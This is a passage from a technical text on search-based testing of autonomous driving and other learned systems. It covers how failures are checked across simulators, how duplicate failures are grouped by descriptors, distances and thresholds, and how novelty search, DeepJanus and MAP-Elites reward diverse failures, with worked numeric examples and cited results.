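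The study's searches took about 1,395 hours in total, whereas checking more than 6,000 failures took a little over 25 hours, or about 2% as long. Re-running failures afterwards therefore adds little time if a second simulator is ready. Preparing one is harder because the roads and surroundings have to match, and in this study BeamNG and Udacity had to run on separate computers. Sorokin and colleagues expect more difficulty with complete driving stacks, which usually work with only one simulator.

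A failure that occurs in two simulators is more likely to be real, but one that occurs in only one of them may still be real. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in two simulators, one of which needs much more computation than the other. The simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Most of the matching verdicts were passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators.

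More often, the slower simulator reported a failure that the faster one missed. For one of the systems, the slower simulator produced LiDAR data, while the faster one bypassed perception by supplying the true positions of obstacles. Perception failures could not occur in the faster simulator, so a tester who required the two to agree would discard those failures. The second simulator therefore has to run the component that failed. The faster simulators were also only 1.8 to 4 times as fast, which limits how much time a tester would save by using them.

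Rebuilding a test in the real world gives stronger evidence but takes more effort. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, tested models that answer questions about images from a camera inside a car. They recreated 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle, which took up to six hours. For one model, the rendered and real scenes agreed 89% of the time on whether it was right or wrong about a feature. This figure covers twelve features per scene and includes tests that had passed, so it is not the share of failures that recurred.

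Many of the disagreements involved luggage on the back seat or belted drivers in black shirts. Sorokin and Friedl suggest that a black belt is easy to overlook against a black shirt in the rendered image. A cluster of missed seat belts on black shirts could therefore be a rendering fault.

### What to compare

The tester can now look for duplicates among the remaining failures by comparing their descriptors. A descriptor is the list of numbers or events that represents a failure.

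| Descriptor | Failures it puts together | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test parameters | Similar test settings | Different reactions to similar settings | Test inputs |
| Trajectories | Similar movements | Why the vehicle moved that way | Recorded positions and speeds |
| Sequences of events | The same events in the same order | Exact timing, and any event not on the list | Recording and rules for detecting events |
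| Image embeddings | Scenes that look alike | What the system got wrong in the scene | Input images |
| Internal activations | Inputs that produce similar values inside a network | Faults outside that network | The network's internals |

Test parameters are always available, but there can be too many of them. A scenoRITA test contains 10 to 30 other road users with nine attributes each, or up to 270 numbers, and many describe road users the car never meets. Huai and colleagues use only what the program recorded at the moment of the violation to find duplicates. For a collision, this is the car's position and speed, the side of the impact, and the type, size and speed of whatever it hit.

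When a descriptor uses trajectories, which runs count as duplicates depends on whose movements it records. According to Huai and colleagues, AVFuzzer removes duplicates by comparing the paths of the other vehicles. It can therefore treat two runs with the same traffic as duplicates even if the tested car brakes in one and swerves in the other.

*BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) describes each run by the tested car's own behaviour. The program resamples the car's recorded motion every 0.1 seconds and summarises each one-second window with eight statistics per attribute, such as the mean and variance of the speed. It then sorts the windows into ten groups of similar behaviour, so that each run becomes a sequence of group numbers. One number might correspond to steady cruising and another to braking. The method needs no access to Apollo's code, but the groups depend on the runs processed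 so far, and their meaning can change when the program updates them.

Image embeddings suit systems that interpret images. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, so that similar images get similar numbers. Sorokin and Friedl compare cabin scenes using embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. This groups scenes with similar contents but ignores the answers of the model being tested. One of the models they tested most often misjudged the driver's emotion and the direction of the baby seat. These two errors could occur in nearly identical images and end up in the same cluster.

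Internal activations are the values that a network's intermediate layers compute for an input. They record part of the processing that led to the error, so they may indicate its cause better than the input or the outcome does. Two missed pedestrians could look different in the images and still produce similar activations. However, a layer can have thousands of values, many of them unrelated to the failure, and suppliers of commercial systems may not give testers access to them. Lack of access can also prevent testers from computing heatmaps that use a network's internals to show which parts of an image most influenced its output.

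### How distance can mislead

A distance turns two descriptors into one number. Euclidean (straight-line) distance is the usual choice for parameters. In the pedestrian example, the scaled values of F1 and F2 differ by 0.011 in elevation, 0.04 in distance and 0 in rain. Those of F1 and F5 differ by 0.511, 0.52 and 0.70.

F1 to F2: √(0.011² + 0.04² + 0²) ≈ 0.04

F1 to F5: √(0.511² + 0.52² + 0.70²) ≈ 1.01

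The rain failure is therefore about 24 times as far from F1 as the other glare failure is.

Scaling changes which failure is closer to F1. In the original units, F1 and F3 differ by 1 metre and 0.1 in rain, giving a distance of about 1.0, while F1 and F2 differ by 1 degree and 2 metres, giving about 2.2, so F3 appears closer. After scaling, F2 is closer, at 0.04 compared with 0.10, because rain, which is measured in small numbers, now carries equal weight. Scaling by range is also partly arbitrary. If the tester had allowed pedestrians up to 110 metres away, every difference in pedestrian distance would count half as much.

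Measuring the distance between two scenes requires a separate rule for categories. Sorokin and Friedl add 1 for each category that differs, and for each numerical feature they add the difference divided by the feature's range. Changing a suitcase from yellow to anthracite therefore adds as much distance as turning it through its full range of 120 degrees.

Irrelevant parameters cause a bigger problem. Suppose each pedestrian test also has k parameters that do not affect the detector, such as the positions of parked cars outside its view, and each takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1. The squared difference between two such values averages 1/6, so each irrelevant parameter adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance between any two failures, whether or not they share a cause. The table gives the square root of the average squared distance, and the last column uses a normal approximation.

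| Irrelevant parameters | F1 to F2 | F1 to F5 | Ratio | Chance that F5 is closer to F1 than F2 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.01 | 24 | 0% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 12 | 1.41 | 1.74 | 1.2 | 13% |
| 30 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 1.1 | 24% |

With 30 irrelevant parameters, the two distances differ by only a tenth, and about one time in four the rain failure is closer to F1 than F2 is.

A tester can look for irrelevant parameters by changing one at a time and checking whether the score moves. But a parameter can be irrelevant to one failure and essential to another. Rain and distance don't affect the glare failures, yet they define the distant-rain region, so no single set of weights is right for both failure modes. The sixth failure, at 8 degrees, 58 metres and rain of 0.6, seemed to belong with F5 because rain and distance were counted. By elevation alone, it is 0.04 from F1 and 0.47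 from F5, which correctly groups it with F1.

Methods for comparing sequences differ in how they treat time. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses two sequences until they match as well as possible, then adds up the differences that remain. Edit distance, which *Dynasto* uses for sequences of events, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. BehAVExplor compares the sequences position by position, adds the difference in their lengths, and divides by the longer length.

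Two invented pairs of runs, recorded as one symbol per second, show how much the choice matters. In the first pair, one car cruises for two seconds, brakes for one and stops for one, while the other takes twice as long over each step. In the second pair, one car accelerates, cruises, turns, brakes and stops, while the other spends an extra second accelerating, so its recording ends while it is braking.

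| Pair | Time warping | Edit distance | BehAVExplor's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour at half the pace | 0 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Same behaviour one second late | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |

Cheng and colleagues rejected time warping because it gives a distance of zero between a normal run and one in which the car crawls behind a slow vehicle. They need to distinguish the two because failing to reach the destination in time is one of the violations they look for. But under their own distance, a one-second delay counts as an almost complete change of behaviour. Edit distance is less sensitive to such a delay but still distinguishes the slow run from the normal one.

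### Setting a duplicate threshold

The threshold, like the share of near-duplicates, should come from examples judged by hand. The tester selects some pairs of failures, including difficult ones, replays them, and labels each pair as the same or different. The labels should rest on evidence that is not in the descriptor, such as which component erred first. Otherwise, they only confirm what the descriptor already contains. The tester then compares the labels with the results of different thresholds.

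The pedestrian failures F1 to F5 make ten pairs. The six pairs of glare failures have distances of 0.04 to 0.21, and the four pairs that include F5, the rain failure, have distances of 0.93 to 1.08. Any threshold between 0.21 and 0.93 reproduces the labels. Adding the sixth failure makes 15 pairs, and no threshold reproduces all their labels, because the sixth is a glare failure but is 0.55 from the rain failure and at least 0.81 from every other glare failure.

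A threshold of 0.3 gets 11 of the 15 pairs right and a threshold of 0.9 gets 13, but the higher threshold is worse because it links the sixth failure to both F5 and F1. A program that joins linked failures would then put all six in one group and lose the rain failure. The lower threshold leaves the sixth failure in a group of its own, so the tester has one extra inspection to do. A tester should therefore judge a threshold by the groups it produces, and accept some duplicates to avoid merging different failures. If every threshold produces bad groups, the descriptor needs to change.

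scenoRITA sets its threshold without labels. A published procedure chooses it automatically from the data, and the clustering algorithm DBSCAN joins failures that lie within that distance of each other. Over 20 runs, this reduced 5,617 violations to 1,146 that the study counts as unique, of which 62 were collisions and the rest were speeding, unsafe lane changes, hard braking and fast acceleration. Three of the authors then checked the groups by hand in a third of the study's experiments and found them correct.

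The check replayed the runs and compared the features used to form the groups. It could reveal a group whose members did not belong together, but not two groups that should have been merged. Splitting is the more likely error here because the descriptor includes the car's position on the map, so one planning fault that appears at ten junctions would count as ten unique violations. The total also adds together the counts from each run, so a violation that recurs in two runs on the same map counts twice.

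BehAVExplor uses a distance threshold of 0.4. Its developers chose this value from a few sampled scenarios with different behaviour, such as three whose distances included 0.67 and 0.72. Such examples set only an upper limit, since any threshold below 0.67 separates those runs. Finding a lower limit would require pairs that a person considers the same. BehAVExplor also applies the threshold to passing tests, to decide whether one is novel enough to keep as a starting point for new tests, rather than to group failures.

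Cheng and colleagues counted the distinct failures by hand, sorting them by the car's behaviour and the reason for the violation. When the car drove straight through a junction without traffic lights, a 12-hour run produced an average of 63.6 violations, of which 9.4 were unique. They found 16 unique violations across all four driving scenarios. They tested an earlier version of Apollo with a different simulator and different requirements, so the gap between 16 and 1,146 does not measure the quality of either search. Much of the gap may come from treating a fault at a new location as a new failure.

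## Rewarding difference while searching

A tester can reward tests during the search for differing from earlier ones, because removing duplicates afterwards cannot recover failures that the search never reached. Sorokin and Friedl describe failing cabin scenes that differ only in the angle of a piece of luggage, and the second of these would earn almost no reward.

Researchers have built difference into the search in three main ways: adding it to the reward, making it the whole reward, or dividing the results into cells and keeping the most severe test in each. All three need a descriptor, so a poor one misdirects the search as well as the grouping.

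### A bonus for unlike trajectories

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) changed the reward that AST gives for a failure. Before this change, a safe run earned −10,000 minus 1,000 times the distance between the car and the pedestrian, and every failure earned 0, whether or not it was new.

The new reward replaces the 0 with a bonus for difference. The program cuts each trajectory into n consecutive segments and represents each segment by the average of its points, c. The distance between two trajectories is the average distance between matching points:

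D(τ, τ′) = (1 / n) × Σ ‖cᵢ − c′ᵢ‖, summed over i = 1 to n

For example, if one path has segment averages at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (10, 0) metres and another has them at (0, 0), (5, 3) and (10, 4), the distances between matching segments are 0, 3 and 4, and D is about 2.3 metres. Using the same number of segments for both paths lets the program compare runs of different lengths, but it also hides differences in speed. If the segments are equal shares of each run, D is almost zero for two cars that follow the same path, even if one drives at half the speed of the other.

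A run τ that ends in failure then earns:

(γ / μ) × Σ D(τ, τᵢ), summed over i = 1 to μ

Here γ is a weight the tester chooses, and τ₁ to τ_μ are failures the search has already found. μ cannot exceed the number of failures the tester asked AST to return.

In the experiment, two cars approached a crosswalk in a single lane, the first from 20 metres away at 11.1 m/s and the second 17 metres behind it at 12.5 m/s. A pedestrian on each side tried to cross. AST controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the cars' sensors. A failure was a gap of less than 0.5 metres between the lead car and a pedestrian, or between the two cars. Both versions of AST ran Monte Carlo tree search for the same number of iterations, and each returned 25 failures.

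| Type of failure | Original reward | With difference bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car and pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Lead car and pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Second car and lead car | 0 | 6 |

With the original reward, AST kept finding failures in which a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. Adding the bonus also produced failures in which the lead car braked too little or the second car followed too closely. Normalised entropy over the three types rose from 0 to 0.86, but 60% of the failures were still caused by the pedestrian. The types also describe who approached whom, which only roughly indicates the weakness in the car.

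The bonus also has a flaw. It averages the distance to all earlier failures, which pushes the search towards extremes and gives it little incentive to fill gaps. Suppose the search has found two failures whose trajectories are 10 metres apart. An exact copy of either one has an average distance of 5 metres from the pair. A new trajectory halfway between them has the same average, so both get the same bonus. A trajectory outside the pair, 5 metres from the nearer one, has an average of 10 metres and gets a larger bonus.

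For unavoidable collisions, Corso and colleagues designed a separate reward based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that define safe distances lengthwise and sideways. When a car is closer to another road user than both distances allow, it must respond properly, for instance by braking hard enough. The study required braking at 0.7 g. At that rate, and with no response delay, a car travelling at 11.1 m/s needs 11.1² / (2 × 6.86), or about 9.0 metres, to stop for someone standing ahead.

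Let f be the share of time steps in which the car's response is improper. A collision counts as a failure only if f exceeds a chosen limit. In the published formula, all other completed runs earn −10,000 − 1,000 × f, so more improper behaviour lowers the reward. The accompanying explanation implies the opposite sign, because it describes a higher f as progress towards a collision for which the car is to blame.

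They tested this reward with one pedestrian, sampling 1,000 disturbance sequences from each trained adversary. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision, where, for example, the pedestrian walked into its side. With the new reward, every collision involved some improper behaviour, which in most cases lasted more than a quarter of the run. But this reward doesn't discourage repetition, and they left combining it with the difference bonus for future work.

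The 2019 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the cars followed a simple rule for keeping a safe gap. PToP, the 2026 tool from Liang and colleagues, applies a related idea to complete driving stacks. It uses Stein variational gradient descent to move a whole set of starting arrangements at once, pulling them towards high-risk arrangements and pushing neighbours apart. On Apollo, Autoware and an end-to-end driving system, PToP improved on the baselines by up to 27.68% in violation rate, 9.6% in scenario diversity and 16.78% in map coverage. Varying the starting conditions can also help without any repulsion. In *Dynasto*, doing so revealed about 22% more failure clusters, although a genetic algorithm did not find significantly more than random sampling.

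### Novelty search

Novelty search rewards only difference. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) proposed it for problems in which the objective misleads the search. In a maze scored by distance to the exit, for example, a dead end near the exit scores better than the start of a longer route that reaches it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), novelty search solved a maze in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded progress to the goal, and it produced simulated two-legged robots that walked significantly further. In failure search, a severity score can similarly mislead by leading every run into the glare basin.

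The usual novelty score, as given in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, is the average distance from a test x to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1 / k) × Σ dist(x, xᵢ), summed over the k nearest tests xᵢ

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier tests. One common rule adds a test to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. The archive records where the search has been, so tests that return there receive lower novelty scores.

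In the pedestrian example, suppose the archive contains F1, F3 and F4, k is 3, and the descriptor is the scaled test parameters. For simplicity, the calculation excludes the current population.

| Test | Cause | Distances to F1, F3 and F4 | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | Glare | 0.04, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.09 |
| F5 | Distant rain | 1.01, 0.93, 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Sixth failure (8 degrees, 58 m, rain 0.6) | Glare | 0.88, 0.81, 0.95 | 0.88 |

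With a threshold of 0.3, F5 enters the archive and F2 does not, as the tester would want. The sixth failure also enters, even though it has the same cause as the three already there.

The choice of k affects how many copies the archive accepts. Suppose that F5 has joined F1, F3 and F4, and the search then tries a near-copy of it, with the sun at 51 degrees, the pedestrian at 49 metres and rain of 0.8. This test is only 0.02 from F5, but its next two neighbours are glare failures almost one unit away, so its novelty is 0.67 and it enters. A second near-copy would score about 0.33 and also enter. A third would score near zero, because it would have three rain failures close by. With k set to 1, the archive would reject the first copy, but the score would depend on a single neighbour.

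Rewarding novelty alone also rewards tests that pass. In the example, about 78% of the parameter space contains no failures, so a search for novel parameters would spend most of its time there. It would spread tests out much as random sampling does, but with extra computation. Lehman and Stanley therefore measure novelty in behaviour. Many different inputs lead to the same behaviour, so the space to cover is smaller.

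Testers often combine novelty with severity. Suppose a search ranks tests by (1 − w) × severity + w × novelty, where severity is the negative of the detector's score. Suppose also that F2 has a severity of 0.6 and F5 has 0.2. The table also includes a passing test in dry weather, with the sun overhead and the pedestrian 60 metres away, which has a severity of −0.5 and a novelty of 1.22.

| Weight on novelty (w) | F2 (glare) | F5 (distant rain) | Passing test |
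|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 1.05 |

At a weight of 0.2 the search ranks another glare failure first, and at 0.9 it ranks a test that passes easily first. F5 ranks first only for weights between about 0.30 and 0.77. The tester cannot calculate this range in advance, because it depends on how severe the undiscovered failures are, and it changes as the archive grows.

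### DeepJanus and the boundary of failure

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) combined novelty with a search for the point where failures begin. Its tool, DeepJanus, evolves pairs of similar inputs until the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. In the pedestrian example, a finished pair might have the sun at 10.1 degrees in one input and 9.9 in the other, with the same distance and rain. The tester could use several such pairs to see where the glare condition starts.

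DeepJanus uses NSGA-II with two objectives. For a pair with members a and b, it maximises a measure of quality:

(distance to the nearest archived pair) − c × (distance between a and b)

The first term spreads the pairs along the boundary, and the second keeps the members of each pair similar. The constant c was 0.1 for digit images and 0.01 for roads.

DeepJanus minimises its other objective, which draws pairs of inputs towards the boundary. Each input has a score e, which is positive when the system behaves correctly and negative when it fails. For inputs a and b, the objective is e(a) × e(b) if this product is positive, and −1 otherwise. Two passing inputs with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.20, and lowering the first score to 0.1 reduces the product to 0.04. Once one input fails and the other passes, the objective is −1, and making the failure more severe does not lower it further. If both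 inputs fail, the product is positive again, so minimising it pushes the pair back towards the boundary.

DeepJanus adds a boundary pair to its archive if the pair is farther than a threshold from every archived pair. Otherwise it compares the pair with its nearest archived neighbour and keeps the one whose members are more alike. It also replaces some of the most dominated pairs with new ones in each generation. These additions resemble those of NSGA-II-D, which still covered failures less well than random search in the valet-parking study. But in preliminary trials of DeepJanus without the novelty term, the search tended to get stuck and cover only a tiny part of the boundary.

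Riccio and Tonella tested a better and a poorer version of each of two systems, a classifier of handwritten digits and a lane-keeping network. They then checked whether the failing inputs at the boundary were valid. People had to recognise the intended number in each digit, and the sharpest curve of each road had to meet the US highway guideline of a 47-foot radius at 15 miles per hour.

| System | Version | Valid boundary failures |
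|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 99.1% accurate | 69 of 90 |
| Digit classifier | 84.3% accurate | 82 of 90 |
| Lane keeping | Trained on varied roads | 1 of 142 |
| Lane keeping | Trained on one winding road | 56 of 229 |

The results separate the better systems from the poorer ones. The difference is especially clear for lane keeping, where the better network failed almost only on roads that engineers should not build. The results also show that a search for varied boundary failures can return mostly invalid tests, so testers still have to check whether each test is plausible. The study did not count the causes of failure, and 56 roads of different shapes may all expose the same gap in the training data. Both networks are small by current standards, so the method is of more lasting interest than the figures.

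### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search avoids a single trade-off between severity and novelty by letting tests compete only with similar tests. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a score and a few descriptors, and divides the range of each descriptor into intervals to form a grid. For failure search, the score is severity. The algorithm then works as follows:

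1. Run a number of random tests and place each in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several fall in one cell, keep the most severe.
2. Choose a filled cell at random and make a slightly altered copy of its test.
3. Run the copy and record its descriptors and severity.
4. Place it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a less severe test. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

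Step 2 does not depend on severity, so a mild rain failure is as likely to produce an altered copy as a severe glare failure. The copy can land in a different cell from its parent, so progress in one part of the grid can help in another.

Suppose that the tester of the pedestrian detector chooses sun elevation and rain as descriptors, with three intervals each. The first tests include the six failures and two passes. F1 to F4 have detector scores of −0.5, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.3, and all fall in the cell for low sun and light rain, which keeps only F2. The grid then looks like this, with negative scores for misses:

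| Sun elevation | Rain 0–0.33 | Rain 0.33–0.67 | Rain 0.67–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 degrees | F2 (−0.60) | Sixth failure (−0.35) | Empty |
| 30–60 degrees | Pass (0.30) | Empty | F5 (−0.20) |
| 60–90 degrees | Pass (0.50) | Empty | Empty |

If the algorithm now selects F5 and raises the sun to 70 degrees, the copy still fails because of distant rain and fills the bottom-right cell. With enough tests, failures would fill the top row and the right-hand column, and the other four cells would contain passes. Severity no longer causes the search to abandon the rain failures. But five cells would contain failures, even though the detector has only two failure modes.

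In MAP-Elites, cell size plays the role of the weight w. With a single cell, the algorithm keeps only the most severe test, as an ordinary optimiser would. If the cells are so small that no two tests share one, it keeps every test regardless of severity.

### DeepHyperion's feature maps

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied MAP-Elites to a digit classifier and to a lane-keeping network in the BeamNG simulator. The researchers chose the descriptors by having people label examples. For digits, three of the researchers labelled 630 images and proposed boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. They then looked for a formula that matched the ratings of each feature. The number of light pixels correlated with boldness at 0.67, and the total gap between parts of the digit correlated with discontinuity at 0.90. They dropped smoothness because the labellers often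 disagreed about it and the best formula had a correlation of only 0.05.

For roads, labelling produced features such as the number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest curve. The researchers added two descriptors of the car's behaviour: its average distance from the lane centre and how much its steering angle varied. Each map used two features, each divided into up to 25 intervals. The researchers ran every tool 30 times for one hour on digits and 10 times for ten hours on roads.

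DeepHyperion found, on average, 1,163 to 7,292 failing digits per run, depending on the features. DeepJanus found 43, and DLFuzz, a tool that alters pixels, found 111. On roads, DeepHyperion found 140 to 213 failures, while DeepJanus found about 5. DeepHyperion also filled significantly more cells with failures for every pair of features. For the two behavioural descriptors, it filled an average of 53 cells with failures, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus.

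The comparison favours DeepHyperion in two ways. DeepJanus looks for boundary pairs and discards similar ones, so it is not designed to collect many failures. The maps also measure diversity using the features that guided DeepHyperion's search but not the other tools' searches. The results show that MAP-Elites spreads failures over the chosen features, but showing that the failures were more varied in general would require a test with independently chosen features.

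The maps can also suggest where a system is weak. Zohdinasab and colleagues marked a cell as high-risk if more than 80% of the tests generated for it failed and the lower limit of the confidence interval was above 65%. Thin, left-leaning digits formed one high-risk area. These percentages come from tests that the search produced by altering its most severe examples, so they do not estimate how often the classifier fails on ordinary digits with the same features.

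On roads, the map of turns and curve sharpness had no high-risk area, whereas the map of the two behavioural descriptors had a clear one. The researchers suggest that behavioural features may be more useful for describing the conditions that trigger failures. But in this study a failure means the car leaves its lane, and one of the behavioural features is the car's distance from the lane centre. A cell in which the car drives near the edge of the lane and then leaves it therefore partly describes the failure itself, and an engineer still needs to know what on the road sends the car to the edge.

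### Fault diversity in reinforcement learning

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and MDPFuzz, a tool that favours unfamiliar sequences of states. The methods were used to test trained policies on three standard tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking a two-legged robot over obstacles, and driving a taxi on a grid. Each method ran 5,000 tests, and each search was repeated with 10 random seeds. Novelty search measured novelty using the three nearest neighbours.

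For the lander, the descriptors were its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. For the walker, they were its distance from the goal and the angle of its body. For the taxi, they were the number of actions before it picked up the passenger and the number between pickup and drop-off. To compare the methods, the study sorted the tests into a 50 × 50 grid. The next table gives the change in the number of distinct failing tests relative to random testing.

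| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | About the same |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites found more failing starting conditions than random testing on every task, while the results of novelty search varied more, both between tasks and between runs. However, several failing conditions may be variants of one failure. When Mazouni and colleagues counted the grid cells that contained failures, only the lander showed a significant gain over random testing, of 189% for MAP-Elites and 138% for novelty search. For the walker and the taxi, the additional failures did not clearly include more kinds of failure, even by the study's own descriptors.

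The lander result also depends on how diversity is measured. When the study compared the states in which the runs ended, using the average distance to the three nearest neighbours, the failures from MAP-Elites and novelty search were up to 30% less diverse than those from random testing. The researchers think the spacecraft first touched down in many different places but then often crashed into the same edge of the landscape. An engineer who distinguishes failures by where the spacecraft first touches down would therefore count far more of them than one who distinguishes them by where it crashes.

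They also repeated the walker experiment with four different pairs of descriptors. The gain in failures for MAP-Elites ranged from 11.5% to 30%. Novelty search found anywhere from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. MAP-Elites is less sensitive to the choice of descriptors because it still selects for severity within each cell, whereas novelty search depends entirely on the descriptors.

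### Recent uses in robotics

Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, searched for terrain that defeats a walking controller. Each terrain had eight bumps or hollows, each set by eight parameters. The simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, received penalties for five kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as stumbling and turning away from the goal. The descriptors were each kind of penalty's share of the total penalty, in steps of 0.1, and whether the robot's pelvis hit the ground.

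Small changes in the robot's starting state could produce very different runs, which would have placed the same terrain in different cells. The researchers therefore ran each terrain 20 times and averaged the penalties. They also subtracted the standard deviation of the penalties from the score, so that terrains on which the robot failed consistently scored higher. The full search took 4 million simulated runs and about eight hours on two graphics processors. Few driving simulators are fast enough for a search on this scale.

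The search produced 930 terrains, 598 of them with a collision. On one, the robot consistently veered to one side on a narrow platform. This happened only at a particular platform width, so hand-built terrain might not have exposed it. The researchers then trained the controller further on a mixture of hand-built and archived terrain. Its success rate on held-out archived terrains was 95.7%, compared with 87.6% for a controller trained with difficult random terrain instead. On difficult random terrain, the two were almost equal, at 99.0% and 98.2%. The method does not ensure that a robot could cross every terrain, so some failures may be unavoidable.

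Scoring situations by regret can reduce that problem. Regret measures how much better a reference policy does than the tested one, so a hopeless position, where both fail, scores low. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used this score in a quality-diversity search for weaknesses in a trained policy for simulated football. The tool, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and adds a dimension for different reference policies.

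### When the cause is not among the descriptors

In all of these studies, people chose the descriptors, either directly or by deciding which behaviour to penalise. In *Searching for test data with feature diversity*, Feldt and Poulding (2017) argue that choosing descriptors gives testers more direct control than using a general measure of diversity. It also limits the search to differences that someone thought to measure.

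Leaving out a descriptor can make MAP-Elites discard a distinct failure. Suppose the tester builds the pedestrian grid with distance and rain as the descriptors and leaves out sun elevation. Glare failures can occur at any distance and in any rain, so they can fill all nine cells. The cell for heavy rain and long distances first holds F5, a rain failure with a severity of 0.2. MAP-Elites then replaces F5 with a test that has the same distance and rain but the sun at 4 degrees, because its severity is 0.6. The grid ends up with a failure in every cell, all of them due to glare.

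The tester could prevent this loss by adding another descriptor, but would need to know which one. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that existing tools consider the diversity of scenarios, of the car's actions and of violations separately, which leaves gaps in coverage. The same violation can follow from different driving conditions and actions. Using all three together would distinguish more failures but also enlarge the grid.

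With ten intervals per descriptor, a grid has 100 cells for two descriptors, 1,000 for three and 1 million for six. At one minute per simulation, running one test in each of the million cells would take almost two years. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that MAP-Elites can also use Voronoi cells, regions around a set of chosen points. The tester can then fix the number of cells, however many descriptors there are. However, each cell covers a wider range of behaviour, so different failures are more likely to compete for the same cell.

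### What coverage measures

The share of filled cells can understate a search's progress because many cells may be impossible to fill. Feldt and Poulding generated arithmetic expressions for software tests, using length and number of digits as features. Their longest search filled 651 of 1,152 cells, or 56.5%. No search could have reached 100%, because an expression cannot contain more digits than characters. Repeatedly drawing new random settings for the generator covered about as much as a guided search, which is another reason to include a random baseline.

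The legged-robot archive is a more extreme case. The search filled 930 of its 200,000 cells, or less than 0.5%. But the five penalty shares must add up to 1, which rules out most combinations. Apart from values that fall exactly on a boundary, only 1,750 combinations of intervals are possible, or 3,500 with the collision descriptor. The search therefore filled about 27% of the possible cells, and the robot's physics may rule out many of the others. Because many cells can't be filled, Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues report the number of terrains instead of the percentage.

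High coverage can also leave a severe failure undiscovered. Shihab and Afrin (2026) demonstrated this in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, using an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew. They ran MAP-Elites, treated each cell it reached as repaired, and measured the worst severity that remained, on a scale where the most severe cell started at 1.

| Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
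|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Shihab and Afrin found that raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not reduce the worst remaining severity. They also proved that no formula based only on the share of covered cells can guarantee a reduction, because a single uncovered cell may be the worst one. Coverage can limit the average severity, or the share of cells that remain severe.

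A worst-case guarantee also requires knowing the maximum distance r from any possible test to the nearest checked one, and the maximum amount L that severity can change per unit of distance. If every checked test has a severity of at most ε, then no failure can be more severe than ε + L × r. For a driving system, L is rarely known. In the pedestrian example, the measure of distance between tests would also have to include sun elevation, because a low sun can turn a pass into a failure even when the pedestrian's distance and the rain stay the same.

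## Sampling failures in proportion to their likelihood

MAP-Elites shows where failures occur but not how often. Each cell of the pedestrian grid holds one test, whether its conditions arise every week or once in ten years. An engineer deciding which failure to fix first needs those frequencies. One way to get them is to sample failures at random, in proportion to how often each would occur in operation, instead of searching for the worst or most likely one.

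### The failure distribution

Let p(x) be the operating distribution, which gives the probability of each set of conditions or disturbances x in use. Suppose someone reports a failure without describing the conditions. The report is evidence about x, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, turns p(x) into the failure distribution:

p(x | failure) = p(x) / P(failure) if the system fails under x, and 0 otherwise

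Dividing by P(failure), the total probability of failure, makes the probabilities of the failing conditions add up to 1 without changing the ratio between any two of them.

In the pedestrian example, glare accounts for 0.8% of driving situations and distant rain for 0.2%, so a perfect sampler returns on average 80 glare failures and 20 rain failures in every 100. A search for the most likely failure returns only one test, which can come from the rarer failure mode. For example, if glare covers 1,000 distinct settings with a probability of 0.0008% each, and distant rain covers 100 with 0.002% each, the most likely failure is a rain failure, although glare causes four times as many failures overall.

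The simplest sampler is plain Monte Carlo simulation, which draws conditions from p(x), runs them all, and keeps the failures. Because the conditions come from p(x), failures are sampled in proportion to their likelihood. Monte Carlo needs about 100 runs per failure in the pedestrian example, and about a million for a system that fails once in a million runs.

### How diffusion-based failure sampling works

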